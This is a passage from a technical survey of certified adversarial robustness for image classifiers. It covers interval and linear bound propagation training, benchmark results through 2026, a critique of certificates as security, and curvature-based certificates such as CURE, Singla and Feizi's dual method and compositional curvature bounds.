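On most of these networks, IBP came within a percentage point of the exact verifier, though it is nearly useless on networks with ordinary training. At 8/255, its error bound of 67.96% was about ten points better than the 78.22% of Wong and colleagues, but at 2/255 Wong and colleagues' residual network still had the better bound, 46.11%. Gowal and colleagues also trained a network on ImageNet, reduced to 64 × 64 pixels, and certified 6.13% of the images at 1/255. This was the first nontrivial certificate on this dataset, though the network misclassified 84% of the clean images.

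### CROWN-IBP

CROWN-IBP, which Huan Zhang and colleagues published in 2020, uses IBP for the pre-activation bounds of the hidden layers and a single CROWN backward pass for the margins. This avoids the backward passes for every hidden neuron, which take up most of CROWN's time. In the two-neuron example, IBP's ranges for the pre-activations are exact, and the backward pass lowers the bound on the output from 4 to 3.

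During training, CROWN-IBP moves gradually from these bounds to plain IBP bounds. The tighter bounds help early on, when the intervals of an untrained network are very wide. In 2021 Shi and colleagues addressed the same problem with initial weights that keep the intervals from growing too fast, which shortened the training schedule.

### Why tighter bounds can train worse networks

It seems odd that CROWN-IBP ends with the looser bound. Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues (2021) compared five bounds in *On the Paradox of Certified Training*, using each for both training and certification. The table gives the certified accuracy and tightness for each bound. Tightness is the area under the curve of certified accuracy against radius on an ordinarily trained MNIST network, so a higher number means a tighter bound. CROWN-IBP here keeps its backward pass throughout instead of switching to IBP.

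| Bound | Tightness | Loss has jumps | Loss is highly sensitive | MNIST, 0.3 | CIFAR-10, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 0.73 | no | no | 86.8% | 29.0% |
| hBox | 1.76 | yes | no | 83.7% | 20.0% |
| CROWN-IBP | 2.15 | yes | yes | 75.4% | 24.3% |
| Fast-Lin / DeepZ | 3.00 | no | yes | 69.8% | 22.8% |
| CROWN | 3.36 | yes | yes | 70.2% | out of memory |

The loosest bound, IBP, gave the best result on both datasets. Across all the experiments, IBP did worse than another method only once, by 0.7 percentage points against CROWN-IBP on a Fashion-MNIST network.

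hBox, which uses intervals for unstable ReLUs and exact linear expressions for everything else, is provably tighter than IBP, so it can certify every image that IBP certifies on the same network. With a perfect optimiser, training with hBox could therefore not do worse than training with IBP. When it does worse, the cause must lie in the search for weights.

Jovanović and colleagues propose two reasons why the search fails. The first is that some bounds jump as the weights change. One example is a network with input x between −1 and 1 and output ReLU(x + w) + 1, where w is a trainable weight. For w between −1 and 1, the smallest output is 1. CROWN's lower line has slope 0 when w is at most 0, which gives the exact bound, but slope 1 when w is positive, which gives a bound of w. As w rises past zero, the bound drops from 1 to 0. The gradient just before the drop is zero, so it gives gradient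 descent no information about the drop. The hBox bound jumps when a neuron becomes stable and an exact expression replaces its interval. IBP and Fast-Lin bounds do not jump.

The other reason is sensitivity, or how the bounds respond to changes in the weights. When the first layer's weights move along a straight line, IBP's bounds are piecewise linear in the distance moved. Fast-Lin and CROWN multiply by u/(u − ℓ) at each unstable neuron, and u and ℓ depend on the weights, so their bounds are ratios of polynomials whose degree can multiply at every layer. With three linear layers of 100 neurons and ReLUs between them, the degree could reach 60,000. Such a function can have many local optima. In one experiment, Fast-Lin's bound was tighter than IBP's at every point along the search direction, but gradient ascent on it stopped at a poor local maximum, with a lower value than gradient ascent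 reached on IBP's bound.

The clearest evidence about jumps comes from a controlled experiment by Jovanović and colleagues, who loosened IBP by widening every interval before each ReLU by a fixed amount ω on each side. They compared this with versions that widen each side by an amount between 0 and ω, which rises and drops back repeatedly as the interval's ends move. These versions are always tighter than the fixed one, but they have jumps. With ω = 1.5 on MNIST, networks trained with the fixed version reached 77.3% certified accuracy. The version with the most jumps reached 11.3%, about what a network achieves by answering "1" for every image. A version with few jumps reached 79.6%, slightly better than the fixed one, so a tighter bound can make up for an occasional jump.

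The two properties don't predict the whole ranking, since CROWN-IBP has both faults and still beat Fast-Lin, which has only one. Jovanović and colleagues tried to repair the tighter bounds, but fixing one property tended to worsen another, and none of the modified bounds beat IBP.

*Gaussian Loss Smoothing Enables Certified Training with Tight Convex Relaxations* (2024) changes the loss instead of the bound. It replaces the loss at the current weights with the average loss over normally distributed random changes to those weights. In the CROWN example, noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 turns the drop at w = 0 into a smooth slope. At w = 0, the averaged bound is about 0.54, and its gradient of about −3.5 moves the search back towards negative w, where the bound is exact. Smoothing lets tight relaxations train better networks, which supports the explanation that the loss surface was the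 obstacle, though the leading methods of 2026 still use IBP.

### Mixing attacks with bounds

Training on the full IBP bound restricts the network more than necessary when a stronger verifier will do the final check. Newer methods therefore train on a loss between the loss under attack, which underestimates the worst-case loss, and the IBP loss, which overestimates it. The mixed loss is not a valid bound, but the certificates are still valid because branch-and-bound computes them after training.

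SABR, which Müller and colleagues published in 2023, applies IBP to a small part of the norm ball. It runs PGD to find a point with high loss, places a box around that point with a fraction of the full radius, and shifts the box if needed to keep it inside the ball. The smaller box gives narrower intervals at every layer, so training constrains the weights less.

MTL-IBP, which De Palma and colleagues published in 2024, mixes the two losses directly:

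(1 − α) · (loss under attack) + α · (IBP loss).

The closely related CC-IBP mixes the margins before computing the loss. Suppose there is one rival class, PGD finds a margin of 1, and IBP proves only that the margin is at least −9. The cross-entropy is 0.31 for the first margin and 9.00 for the second, and the true worst loss lies between them. With α = 0.1, MTL-IBP gives a loss of 0.9 × 0.31 + 0.1 × 9.00 ≈ 1.18. CC-IBP gives a mixed margin of 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 9 = 0, and so a loss of 0.69.

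In all three methods, a single parameter moves the loss continuously from adversarial training to IBP training. Lowering the weight on IBP raises clean accuracy. It also raises certified accuracy, until the verifier can no longer prove much about the network.

### Learning from a robust teacher

Networks trained only on PGD examples remain more accurate than certified ones. Two methods from 2026 try to transfer some of that accuracy through distillation, in which a student network learns to imitate a teacher network. In both methods, the teacher has the same architecture as the student but trains only against PGD.

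*Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (De Palma, 2026) trains a student network to match a teacher's features, the values that enter the last layer. Its method, CC-Dist, mixes the student's features under attack with their IBP bounds. It then adds a penalty to the CC-IBP loss for the largest squared distance between these mixed features and the teacher's features on the clean image.

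On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, one teacher correctly classified 88.23% of clean images and 73.26% under AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks, but branch-and-bound certified it on only 1.2% of the first 500 test images. The student scored 81.55% on clean images and 70.71% under attack, and the verifier certified it on 64.4% of the same 500. Over six training runs, adding distillation to CC-IBP raised mean clean accuracy from 79.83% to 81.59% and mean certified accuracy from 63.51% to 64.43%. At 8/255, distillation improved clean accuracy by about one percentage point but made no significant difference to certified accuracy.

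*Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026) introduces AD-CERT, which matches class probabilities instead. It trains the student to reproduce the teacher's probabilities for the clean image when given the attacked one, while a separate IBP loss keeps the student verifiable. Matching probabilities gives the margin a finite target, whereas ordinary adversarial training always rewards a larger margin. If the teacher assigns 80% to the correct class and 10% to a rival, the target margin is ln(0.8/0.1) ≈ 2.1.

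Melis and colleagues trained networks with AD-CERT and CC-Dist on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, using the same teacher and settings for both. AD-CERT reached a certified accuracy of 65.20% and CC-Dist 59.80%. But the settings had been chosen for AD-CERT, and De Palma's own CC-Dist networks did much better than 59.80%. Melis and colleagues accept that further tuning could narrow the gap.

### Certified accuracy in 2026

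The table gives clean accuracy followed by certified accuracy, for ℓ∞ perturbations. TinyImageNet has 200 classes and images of 64 × 64 pixels. The first four rows come from *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, in which Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026) retuned the older methods. Where they list two settings for a method, the table shows the one with the higher certified accuracy.

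| Method | CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 69.18% / 55.99% | 50.98% / 35.35% | 32.12% / 21.60% | α,β-CROWN, 1,000 s |
| CROWN-IBP | 76.33% / 60.94% | 52.47% / 34.41% | 30.82% / 22.20% | α,β-CROWN, 1,000 s |
| SABR | 80.15% / 64.44% | 54.93% / 34.96% | 40.61% / 28.86% | α,β-CROWN, 1,000 s |
| MTL-IBP | 79.87% / 64.54% | 54.18% / 35.27% | 39.75% / 30.67% | α,β-CROWN, 1,000 s |
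| CC-Dist | 81.59% / 64.43% | 55.18% / 35.05% | 43.86% / 27.61% | OVAL, 600 s |
| AD-CERT | 79.21% / 65.08% | 53.69% / 35.84% | 40.06% / 28.19% | α,β-CROWN |

At a radius of 2/255, the best certified accuracy rose from 53.89% in 2018, for a single network, to 65.08%. At 8/255 it rose only from 32.04% to 35.84%, and well-tuned IBP comes within half a point of the best method in the table. SortNet, an architecture built to be 1-Lipschitz, does better at 8/255, with 54.84% clean and 40.39% certified accuracy. De Palma suggests that ReLU networks may have fundamental limitations at that radius. SortNet falls well behind the newer methods on the two smaller-radius benchmarks.

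### How researchers compare the methods

Every method in the table can trade clean accuracy for certified accuracy, but most papers report only one setting per benchmark. A method can therefore appear better because its developers chose a different compromise or tuned it more. Kaulen and colleagues instead compare Pareto fronts. A setting is on the front if no other setting improves one kind of accuracy without lowering the other.

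A new search ran 300 training trials per method on each benchmark, with an optimiser choosing all the settings together. The older methods improved considerably. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, CROWN-IBP reached 76.33% clean and 60.94% certified accuracy, up from 67.60% and 57.11% in a recent benchmark study. At 8/255, all four tuned methods contributed to the combined front. On TinyImageNet, tuned MTL-IBP certified more images than AD-CERT, whose paper had compared it with the earlier MTL-IBP figure of 27.73%.

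Small differences may also be due to chance. Repeating the training with different random seeds gave standard deviations of up to half a percentage point. AD-CERT's reported lead over the best earlier ReLU networks averages 0.37 points on the CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet benchmarks, which is too small to establish a ranking.

Researchers also commonly tune on the test images, which is a more basic problem. Kaulen and colleagues did the same to keep their results comparable, then repeated the CIFAR-10 search with separate validation images. Every method's front got worse at 2/255, and nearly all the results got worse at 8/255. The published figures, including most of the table above, therefore probably overstate how well these methods work on new images.

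They also recommend a shorter time limit for verification. Cutting it from 1,000 to 100 seconds per image left the CIFAR-10 fronts unchanged and reduced the total verification time for MTL-IBP at 2/255 from 1,311 hours to 208.

### Certificates and security

Even a correct figure for certified accuracy covers only a narrow kind of attack. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that certificates may offer more "security theater" than security. A deployed system doesn't know an image's true label or whether someone has already altered the image, so it may certify a wrong prediction or an adversarial example. Even a classifier that gives the same answer for every input would be certified on all of them.

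The norm ball also leaves out many changes, such as a small rotation of the picture. Cullen and colleagues add that an attacker who can see the certificates learns where not to look for adversarial examples, so they recommend restricting access. They worry most that the word "guarantee" could lead users to neglect other protections.

Wong and Kolter's test-time check partly answers the objection, because an adversarial example can pass it only if the attacker moved the image further than the certified radius. Cullen and colleagues accept this guarantee when there is a known limit on how far the attacker can move the image, but in practice the limit may be unknown.

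They also consider the reply that partial protection is still an improvement, and that researchers who develop a technique for specialists are not responsible for how others later advertise it. They grant that certificates can improve security and that basic research is valuable. But they answer that people without technical training will eventually rely on these systems, so researchers should state the norm, the radius and the possibility of a wrong prediction whenever they present a certificate.

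## 2019 and 2020: from measuring curvature to certifying with it

A curvature certificate requires a proven limit on the second derivative throughout the norm ball. Researchers first measured curvature without proving such a limit, because it might explain why some networks resist attacks better than others. Certifying robustness with curvature required a different kind of calculation, which appeared in 2020.

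### Curvature and the distance to an adversarial example

Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa*, studied how adversarial training changes the curvature of the loss. They took normally trained networks, trained them a little longer on adversarial examples, and compared the Hessian of the loss with respect to the input pixels before and after. For a CIFAR-10 image, this Hessian has 3,072 eigenvalues, each giving the curvature along one direction. The extra training greatly reduced the curvature at 100 random test images.

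The extra training also narrowed the gap between one-step and multi-step attacks. At an ℓ∞ radius of 4/255, a one-step attack left the original CIFAR-10 network with 38.0% accuracy, and 20-step PGD left it with 0.2%. After the extra training, accuracy was 61.0% under the one-step attack and 56.9% under PGD. When the loss is nearly linear around an image, the first gradient already points in almost the best direction, so more steps add little.

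To connect curvature with distance, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues considered two classes and ℓ2 perturbations. Let c be the amount by which the loss must rise before the decision changes, and let g be the gradient of the loss at the input. Let ν be the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian H, assumed positive, and u its unit eigenvector. If the loss is exactly quadratic near the input, a perturbation δ raises it by

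gᵀδ + ½ δᵀHδ.

For a perturbation of length α, this is at most ‖g‖α + ½να². Moving along u, with the right sign, achieves a rise of |gᵀu|α + ½να². Setting each expression equal to c gives a lower and an upper bound on the length r of the shortest adversarial perturbation:

(‖g‖/ν)(√(1 + 2νc/‖g‖²) − 1) ≤ r ≤ (|gᵀu|/ν)(√(1 + 2νc/(gᵀu)²) − 1).

When ‖g‖ = 1, c = 1 and |gᵀu| = 0.5, the distance r lies between 0.73 and 1 for ν = 1, between 0.50 and 0.59 for ν = 4, and between 0.33 and 0.37 for ν = 12. Higher curvature brings the adversarial example closer even though the loss and gradient at the input stay the same.

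The two bounds coincide when the gradient points along u. On CIFAR-10, the average cosine between the gradient and u was 0.43 before the extra training and 0.90 after it, compared with about 0.02 for two random directions.

### The CURE regulariser

To test whether low curvature causes the robustness or merely accompanies it, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues trained networks to have low curvature without showing them adversarial examples. Their method, CURE, starts from a penalty on the sum of the squared eigenvalues of H. This sum equals the average of ‖Hz‖² over normally distributed random vectors z.

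Computing H itself would take too long, since it has over nine million entries for each CIFAR-10 image. CURE replaces the product Hz with a difference of two gradients:

Hz ≈ (∇ℓ(x + hz) − ∇ℓ(x)) / h,

where ℓ is the loss and h a small step. Each product then takes one extra backward pass. Only a few eigenvalues are large in practice, so CURE applies the penalty along directions already known to have high curvature instead of averaging over random ones.

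The step h must not be too small, because the scores of a ReLU network are piecewise linear and their Hessian is zero almost everywhere, even near a sharp bend. Suppose a score has slope −1 at the input and slope −3 beyond a bend at distance 0.01. The second derivative at the input is 0, but the difference formula with a step of 0.02 gives −100.

On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, a ResNet-18 with ordinary training had 0.0% accuracy under PGD. CURE raised this to 36.3%, with a clean accuracy of 81.2%, and adversarial training raised it to 43.7%, with a clean accuracy of 79.4%. On a larger network, accuracy under PGD was 41.4% with CURE and 45.8% with adversarial training. Low curvature therefore seems to account for much, but not all, of the robustness that adversarial training provides.

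### Why a measured value proves nothing

The lower bound on r assumes that the quadratic formula stays correct all the way to the decision boundary. A measurement at one point doesn't determine how the function behaves further away, so the bound is not a certificate.

Consider a margin with one input t,

1 − 2σ(100(t − 0.1)),

where σ is the sigmoid. At t = 0 the margin is almost exactly 1, its slope is −0.009 and its second derivative is about −0.9. Treating the margin as quadratic puts the decision boundary at t = 1.47. The real boundary is at 0.1, where the sigmoid rises steeply. The second derivative reaches about 1,900 in size near that point, and using this value in the same calculation gives a radius of 0.032, which is valid.

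Mustafa, Vandermeulen and Kloft (2020), in *Input Hessian Regularization of Neural Networks*, state what a proof requires. Let K_R be the largest operator norm of the margin's Hessian anywhere within distance R of the input. For a positive margin f(x) with gradient ∇f(x), the decision holds within

r = max over R > 0 of min( R, f(x) / (‖∇f(x)‖ + ½ R K_R) ),

using the dual norm for the gradient. This extends the theorem of Hein and Andriushchenko, with the steepest slope in the ball replaced by the slope at x plus an allowance for how much it can change on the way. It reproduces the radius of 1 from the earlier one-input example, where the local slope bound gave 0.78.

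But finding K_R requires searching the whole ball, so during training Mustafa and colleagues assume that the Hessian norm at x is close to its maximum over the ball. Their penalty is therefore an estimate, and they evaluate the trained networks with PGD, not with certificates. On MNIST, at attack radii above 4.0, their networks did better than those trained with Hein and Andriushchenko's gradient penalty.

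Gradient masking can mislead estimates of curvature as well as slope. The earlier network that rounds its pixels also has zero curvature at almost every point, so two gradients measured on its flat steps do not differ. *Scaleable input gradient regularization for adversarial robustness* (2019) describes the scepticism that gradient masking created towards defences built on small gradients.

### The curvature of the decision boundary

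The loss can curve strongly even where the decision boundary is flat, so some researchers measure the curvature of the boundary itself. At each point, a surface has principal curvatures, which describe how sharply it bends in different directions. On a sphere of radius r they all equal 1/r, and on a plane they are all 0. For CIFAR-10, the boundary between two classes has 3,071 principal curvatures at each point.

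Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026), in *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, measured these curvatures for two CIFAR-10 networks with the same architecture and smooth activations, one trained ordinarily and one adversarially. They searched for nearby boundary points in ten perpendicular directions from each of 50 test images. Adversarial training made the boundary much flatter, more so in the directions the search found than in random ones. The training method also affected curvature and distance to the boundary more than the architecture or test accuracy did.

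Paiton and colleagues argue that earlier formulas for boundary curvature are wrong, and they test them on spheres, where the true curvature is known. Their reported error overstates the problem with one formula, from 2016 work by Poole and colleagues. For a radius of 0.1, the true curvature is 10, and the average error is 5 in two dimensions, 2 in five and 1 in ten. These are exactly the errors that would result if the formula got every curvature right but added an extra value of zero for the direction perpendicular to the surface. Another formula, from Moosavi-Dezfooli's 2019 thesis, fails badly on the spheres because it omits the step that scales the gradient to length 1.

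Sun (2025), in *Curvature Dynamic Black-box Attack*, finds a similar pattern using only predicted labels, estimating the boundary's curvature by fitting circles to it during an attack. For an ImageNet network with ordinary training, the average logarithm of the curvature was between 3.24 and 3.44, depending on the distance from the image. For three networks trained to resist ℓ∞ attacks, it was between 0.17 and 2.36. The link between robustness and low curvature is less consistent among robust networks. Of two CIFAR-10 networks trained for ℓ2 robustness, the one Sun ranks as more robust had the more curved boundary at every distance measured.

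### A flatness formula that gives a false radius

Walter, Adilova and colleagues (2026) tried to turn measured curvature into a guarantee in *When Flatness Does (Not) Guarantee Adversarial Robustness*. They used flatness, which means low curvature of the loss with respect to the weights. They derived a formula for the flatness of a network's last layers and concluded that flatness implies local but not global robustness. Opazo (2026), in *When a Flatness Proxy Is Not a Function*, found an error in the resulting certificate.

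The certificate is a claim that the loss rises by at most a chosen tolerance within a certain distance. Its bound on the rise has terms in the squared and cubed distance but no linear term, on the grounds that training has reached a minimum, where the gradient is zero. But training minimises the average loss over all examples, so only the sum of the examples' gradients has to be zero at the minimum, and individual gradients can be far from zero.

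Opazo's counterexample has one input, two classes and three training examples, all at x = 1. Two examples have label 1 and the third has label 0. The best possible classifier assigns probability 2/3 to label 1. The third example's gradient is then opposite in direction to those of the other two and twice as large as each of theirs, so the average gradient is zero.

For an example with label 1, the loss still has a slope of about 0.23 in x. Moving x from 1 to 0.99 raises the loss by 0.00232, but the published formula bounds the rise at 0.000011, less than 1/210 of the true value. With a tolerance of 0.0001, the formula certifies a radius of 0.0299, which easily covers this move of 0.01. Only the guarantee about the loss fails in this example, because the predicted class stays the same.

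The repair puts the missing term back. Let g be the gradient of the loss with respect to the features, the values that enter the last layer, and let D be the largest distance between two classes' weight vectors. Opazo proves that changing the features by d raises the loss by at most

‖g‖‖d‖ + (D²/8)‖d‖².

The second term comes from a proven limit of D²/4 on the curvature, which holds for any features, not only the measured ones. In the counterexample, this bound certifies a radius of 0.00043. That is about 1/70 of the published radius and almost exactly the distance at which the loss actually rises by 0.0001.

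The missing term also matters for trained networks. Opazo tested five CIFAR-10 networks on 2,048 images each, changing the features in the direction of the gradient. With a tolerance of 0.1, the radius from curvature alone failed in 24.43% of cases. The repaired bound held in every test, but at the largest changes, 1% of the features' length, it was typically 38 times the actual rise. The repaired bound certifies changes to the features, so certifying changes to the image also requires a Lipschitz constant for all the earlier layers.

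### The certificate as a dual problem

Singla and Feizi (2020), in *Second-Order Provable Defenses against Adversarial Attacks*, kept the exact margin and combined it with a curvature limit that holds for every input. Let f be the margin against one rival class and x₀ the input. The squared ℓ2 distance to the decision boundary is twice the solution of

minimise ½‖x − x₀‖² subject to f(x) = 0.

The boundary can have any shape, so this problem is hard in general. As with the linear programs of the convex methods, a dual problem gives a lower bound. It moves the constraint into the objective with a multiplier η, which gives the Lagrangian

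½‖x − x₀‖² + η f(x).

Let d(η) be the minimum of the Lagrangian over all x. On the boundary f is zero, so the Lagrangian at each boundary point is half the squared distance from the input to that point. Since d(η) can be no larger than any of these values, it is at most half the squared distance to the boundary, and √(2d(η)) is a valid certified radius whenever d(η) is positive.

It remains to compute d(η). Suppose that the eigenvalues of the Hessian of f lie between m and M everywhere, with m negative and M positive. The Hessian of the Lagrangian is the identity matrix plus η times the Hessian of f, so its eigenvalues lie between 1 + ηm and 1 + ηM. None of them is negative if

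−1/M ≤ η ≤ −1/m.

The Lagrangian is convex for these multipliers because the squared distance curves upwards at least as strongly as ηf can curve downwards. An ordinary descent method then finds the minimum.

The bound is exact if the minimising point x* satisfies f(x*) = 0. In that case x* is on the decision boundary and the lower bound d(η) equals ½‖x* − x₀‖², which proves that no boundary point is closer to x₀.

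The one-input margin f(x) = 2 − x − x² at x₀ = 0 has second derivative −2, so m = −2 and η can go up to ½. At η = ⅓, the Lagrangian is smallest at x = 1, where f is zero. The dual value is ½, so the certified radius is exactly 1.

Now suppose the margin is 2 − x, but the best proven curvature limits are still −2 and 2. The true distance is 2. At the largest permitted multiplier, ½, the Lagrangian is smallest at x = 0.5, which is not on the boundary. The dual value is 0.875, so the certified radius is 1.32. Singla and Feizi define their certificate as ‖x* − x₀‖, which is 0.5 here. The two definitions agree when the bound is exact, and otherwise theirs gives a smaller radius.

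The algorithm searches for the best η by bisection, raising η if f is still positive at the minimising point and lowering it otherwise. It does this 30 times, with up to 20 descent steps for each η. Unlike in Wong and Kolter's method, stopping the descent early is not automatically safe, because the Lagrangian value is too high before the minimum. The descent has to come close to the minimum for the radius to be reliable.

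A second theorem applies the same approach to the attack problem, which is to find the smallest margin within distance ρ of x₀. The corresponding dual problem is convex for η ≥ −m. If the solution lies at distance exactly ρ from x₀, it is provably the worst perturbation in the ball. Singla and Feizi use these points for a form of adversarial training.

### Bounding the Hessian

The limits m and M have to come from the weights. Let Bᵢ be the matrix of slopes of layer i's pre-activations with respect to the input, and Fᵢ the list of slopes of the margin with respect to that layer's outputs. Applying the chain rule twice gives

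∇²f = Σ Bᵢᵀ diag(Fᵢ ⊙ σ″(ẑᵢ)) Bᵢ,

where the sum runs over the hidden layers, σ″ is the activation's second derivative and ⊙ multiplies entry by entry. Each neuron contributes curvature along its own gradient, in proportion to how strongly its activation bends and how much its output affects the margin.

With one hidden layer, σ″ is the only part of the Hessian that depends on the input. Setting it to its largest or smallest value for each neuron gives two fixed matrices that bound the Hessian from above and below. M is the largest eigenvalue of the upper matrix, and m is the smallest eigenvalue of the lower one. Suppose the two neurons from the earlier examples, with pre-activations x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂, use softplus, ln(1 + eᶻ). This is a smooth version of the ReLU whose second derivative lies between 0 and ¼. If the margin is the first output minus the second plus a constant, the first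 neuron can contribute an eigenvalue of at most ½ and the second one of at least −½. So M = ½, m = −½, and η can range from −2 to 2.

In deeper networks, Bᵢ and Fᵢ also change with the input. Singla and Feizi bound their sizes separately. If the activation's slope never exceeds g and its second derivative never exceeds h in size, then

‖∇²f‖ ≤ h Σ rᵢ² sᵢ.

Here rᵢ is a limit on the norm of Bᵢ, computed from r₁ = ‖W₁‖ and

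rᵢ = g ‖Wᵢ‖ rᵢ₋₁.

The number sᵢ is the largest entry in a list that bounds Fᵢ. The list starts at the last hidden layer with the absolute values of the margin's output weights. Each step back to an earlier layer multiplies the list by the absolute values of the weights in between and by g. The resulting limit K holds for every input, so the method sets M = K and m = −K.

Each rᵢ is a product of layer norms, which is the loose Lipschitz bound from 2013, and here it appears squared. With softplus, for which g = 1, and three hidden layers of norm 3, rᵢ² is 9, 81 and 729. The absolute values in sᵢ loosen the bound further because they prevent positive and negative paths from cancelling.

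To keep K small, Singla and Feizi add γK to the training loss, where γ sets the strength of the penalty. Unlike the measured curvature that CURE penalises, K is a proven limit on curvature, so lowering it directly widens the range of permitted multipliers. They compute the layer norms with 25 rounds of power iteration, so a strict proof would have to allow for the underestimate described earlier.

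### Provably closest boundary points

The main test used MNIST networks with sigmoid activations and 1,024 neurons in each hidden layer. The table gives the share of inputs for which the method found a provably worst perturbation at an ℓ2 distance of 0.5 and the share for which it found a provably closest point on the boundary.

| Layers | γ | Test accuracy | Worst perturbation proved | Closest boundary point proved |
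|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 98.77% | 5.05% | 2.24% |
| 2 | 0.03 | 98.30% | 100% | 44.17% |
| 3 | 0 | 98.52% | 0% | 0.12% |
| 3 | 0.05 | 97.60% | 100% | 22.59% |
| 4 | 0 | 98.22% | 0% | 0.01% |
| 4 | 0.07 | 95.24% | 100% | 19.53% |

Without the penalty, the method is almost never exact, and with four layers it is exact for only about one test image in 10,000. With the penalty, it is exact for between a fifth and almost half of the images, although the four-layer network loses three percentage points of accuracy. These results are consistent with the hardness of exact verification, because they cover only the inputs that pass the test, on networks trained so that inputs are likely to pass.

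The difference between the last two columns follows from the limits on η. At a closest boundary point x*, the Lagrangian's gradient is zero only if η equals the distance to x* divided by the size of the margin's gradient there. This value must not exceed −1/m, so the method can be exact only if

|m| · distance ≤ ‖∇f(x*)‖.

The attack problem leads to the same condition, with ρ in place of the distance. Every image satisfied this condition at ρ = 0.5. Many boundary points are further away than 0.5, and a fixed curvature limit rules out more of them as the distance grows, so the method is most likely to be exact for images close to the boundary.

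The penalty also raised certified accuracy. At an ℓ2 radius of 0.5, standard training gave a certified accuracy of 54.17% for two-layer networks and 0.00% for three- and four-layer networks. A light penalty (γ = 0.01) raised this to 83.53% for two layers, 88.33% for three and 89.61% for four. Adding the adversarial training raised the figures further, to 95.59%, 94.99% and 93.41%. The certified radii on such networks were also larger than CROWN's.

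### Limits of the method

The main experiments use only fully connected networks, although the Hessian formula also covers convolutions, which are matrix multiplications with many repeated weights. Singla and Feizi left CIFAR-10 out of their main comparisons because shallow fully connected networks perform poorly on it. The formula requires smooth activations, so for ReLU networks with one hidden layer they construct a quadratic lower bound on the margin instead.

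The certificates usually cover only one other class, the one with the second-highest score. A class with a lower score can still have a decision boundary closer to the input. If the margin over the runner-up is 2 and changes with a constant slope of 1, while the margin over a third class is 3 and changes with a constant slope of 4, the boundaries are at distances 2 and 0.75. A complete certificate for MNIST would take the smallest radius over all nine other classes, so the reported radii and certified accuracies may be too high. Singla and Feizi computed the average radii on 150 randomly chosen images that the network classifies correctly.

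The curvature limits are also global, so they must cover the sharpest curvature anywhere in the input space. For two-layer networks, Singla and Feizi tried local limits, which hold only near the image. The average radius rose from 0.50 to 0.58 with standard training, but only from 1.67 to 1.68 with the strongest penalty tested. A local limit can certify a radius no larger than that of the ball on which it holds. Their procedure uses each new radius to set the next ball, but their description does not make clear whether it enforces this condition. In deeper networks, a simple version of the local limits brought no significant improvement.

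## 2024 to 2026: closed-form curvature radii and Taylor bounds

Singla and Feizi find each certified radius by iterative search. *Compositional Curvature Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (Entesari, Sharifi and Fazlyab, 2024) replaces the search with a formula. The formula uses only the margin, its gradient at the input and a curvature constant computed layer by layer.

### The closed-form radius

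Let m be the margin against one rival class at input x, let g be the dual norm of its gradient there, and let K be its curvature constant. On the straight line from x to x + δ, the gradient has changed by at most Kt‖δ‖ after a fraction t of the way. Adding up these changes from t = 0 to t = 1 gives

m(x + δ) ≥ m(x) + ∇m(x)ᵀδ − ½K‖δ‖².

Within distance ε, the gradient term can lower the margin by at most gε. The perturbation that achieves this has length ε, so it also makes the curvature term as large as possible. The smallest value of the right-hand side is therefore m − gε − ½Kε², which stays positive until ε reaches

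r = (√(g² + 2Km) − g) / K.

The certified radius is the smallest r over all rival classes, not just the r for the runner-up. The formula works for any ℓp norm if g and K use the matching norms.

For example, if m = 2, g = 0.5 and K = 3, the square root is √12.25 = 3.5, so r = (3.5 − 0.5)/3 = 1. At that distance, the gradient can lower the margin by 0.5 and the curvature by another 1.5, which add up to the full margin of 2.

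The 2018 lower bound from Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues has the same form, but it is not a certificate because it uses a measured eigenvalue instead of a proven constant.

The formula can give a smaller radius than a search because it uses the margin and gradient only at x. For the earlier margin 2 − x and a proven curvature limit of 2, the formula gives a radius of 1, while the dual value gives 1.32.

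### When the curvature radius is larger

If L is the margin's Lipschitz constant, the Lipschitz radius for one rival is m/L. The curvature radius is at least as large when

K ≤ 2L(L − g)/m.

With L = 4 in the example above, the Lipschitz radius is 0.5 and the condition holds for any K up to 14. The example has K = 3, well below that limit, and its curvature radius is twice the Lipschitz radius.

The condition depends mainly on how much flatter the margin is at the input than at its steepest point. If g equals L, no positive K satisfies it. A smaller margin makes the condition easier to meet, because the curvature term grows with the square of the distance and so matters less over short distances.

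When there are several rivals, let r₀ be the smallest of their Lipschitz radii. The curvature radius is at least r₀ if each rival's m, g and K satisfy K ≤ 2(m − gr₀)/r₀².

### The curvature constant of a composition

A network applies one layer after another, so its curvature constant can be bounded by a rule for two functions at a time. Suppose f acts on the output of g, where the two functions have Lipschitz constants L_f and L_g and curvature constants K_f and K_g. In the ℓ2 norm, the curvature constant of the combined function is at most

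L_f K_g + K_f L_g².

The term L_f K_g is the inner function's curvature bound multiplied by the outer function's slope bound. The other term, K_f L_g², contains L_g twice. One factor bounds how much the outer function's input changes as the inner function's input changes, and the other comes from the chain rule, which multiplies the outer slope by the inner slope. If L_g = 3, K_g = 1, L_f = 2 and K_f = 0.5, the bound is 2 + 4.5 = 6.5.

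A single layer σ(Wx) has a curvature constant of at most the largest second derivative of σ, times the norm of W, times the length of W's longest row. Entesari and colleagues also give a tighter version, which multiplies each row of W by its own length and takes the norm of the result. Suppose one row is (2, 0) and nine others are (0, 1). The norm of W is 3 and its longest row has length 2, so the simpler bound is 6 times the largest second derivative of σ, while the tighter bound is 4 times it.

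Applying the rule repeatedly requires a Lipschitz constant for each initial part of the network. Singla and Feizi multiply layer norms to get these constants, whereas Entesari and colleagues use LipLT. They compared the two curvature bounds by running Singla and Feizi's search with each on a six-layer MNIST network trained to have low curvature. The new bound gave larger certified radii.

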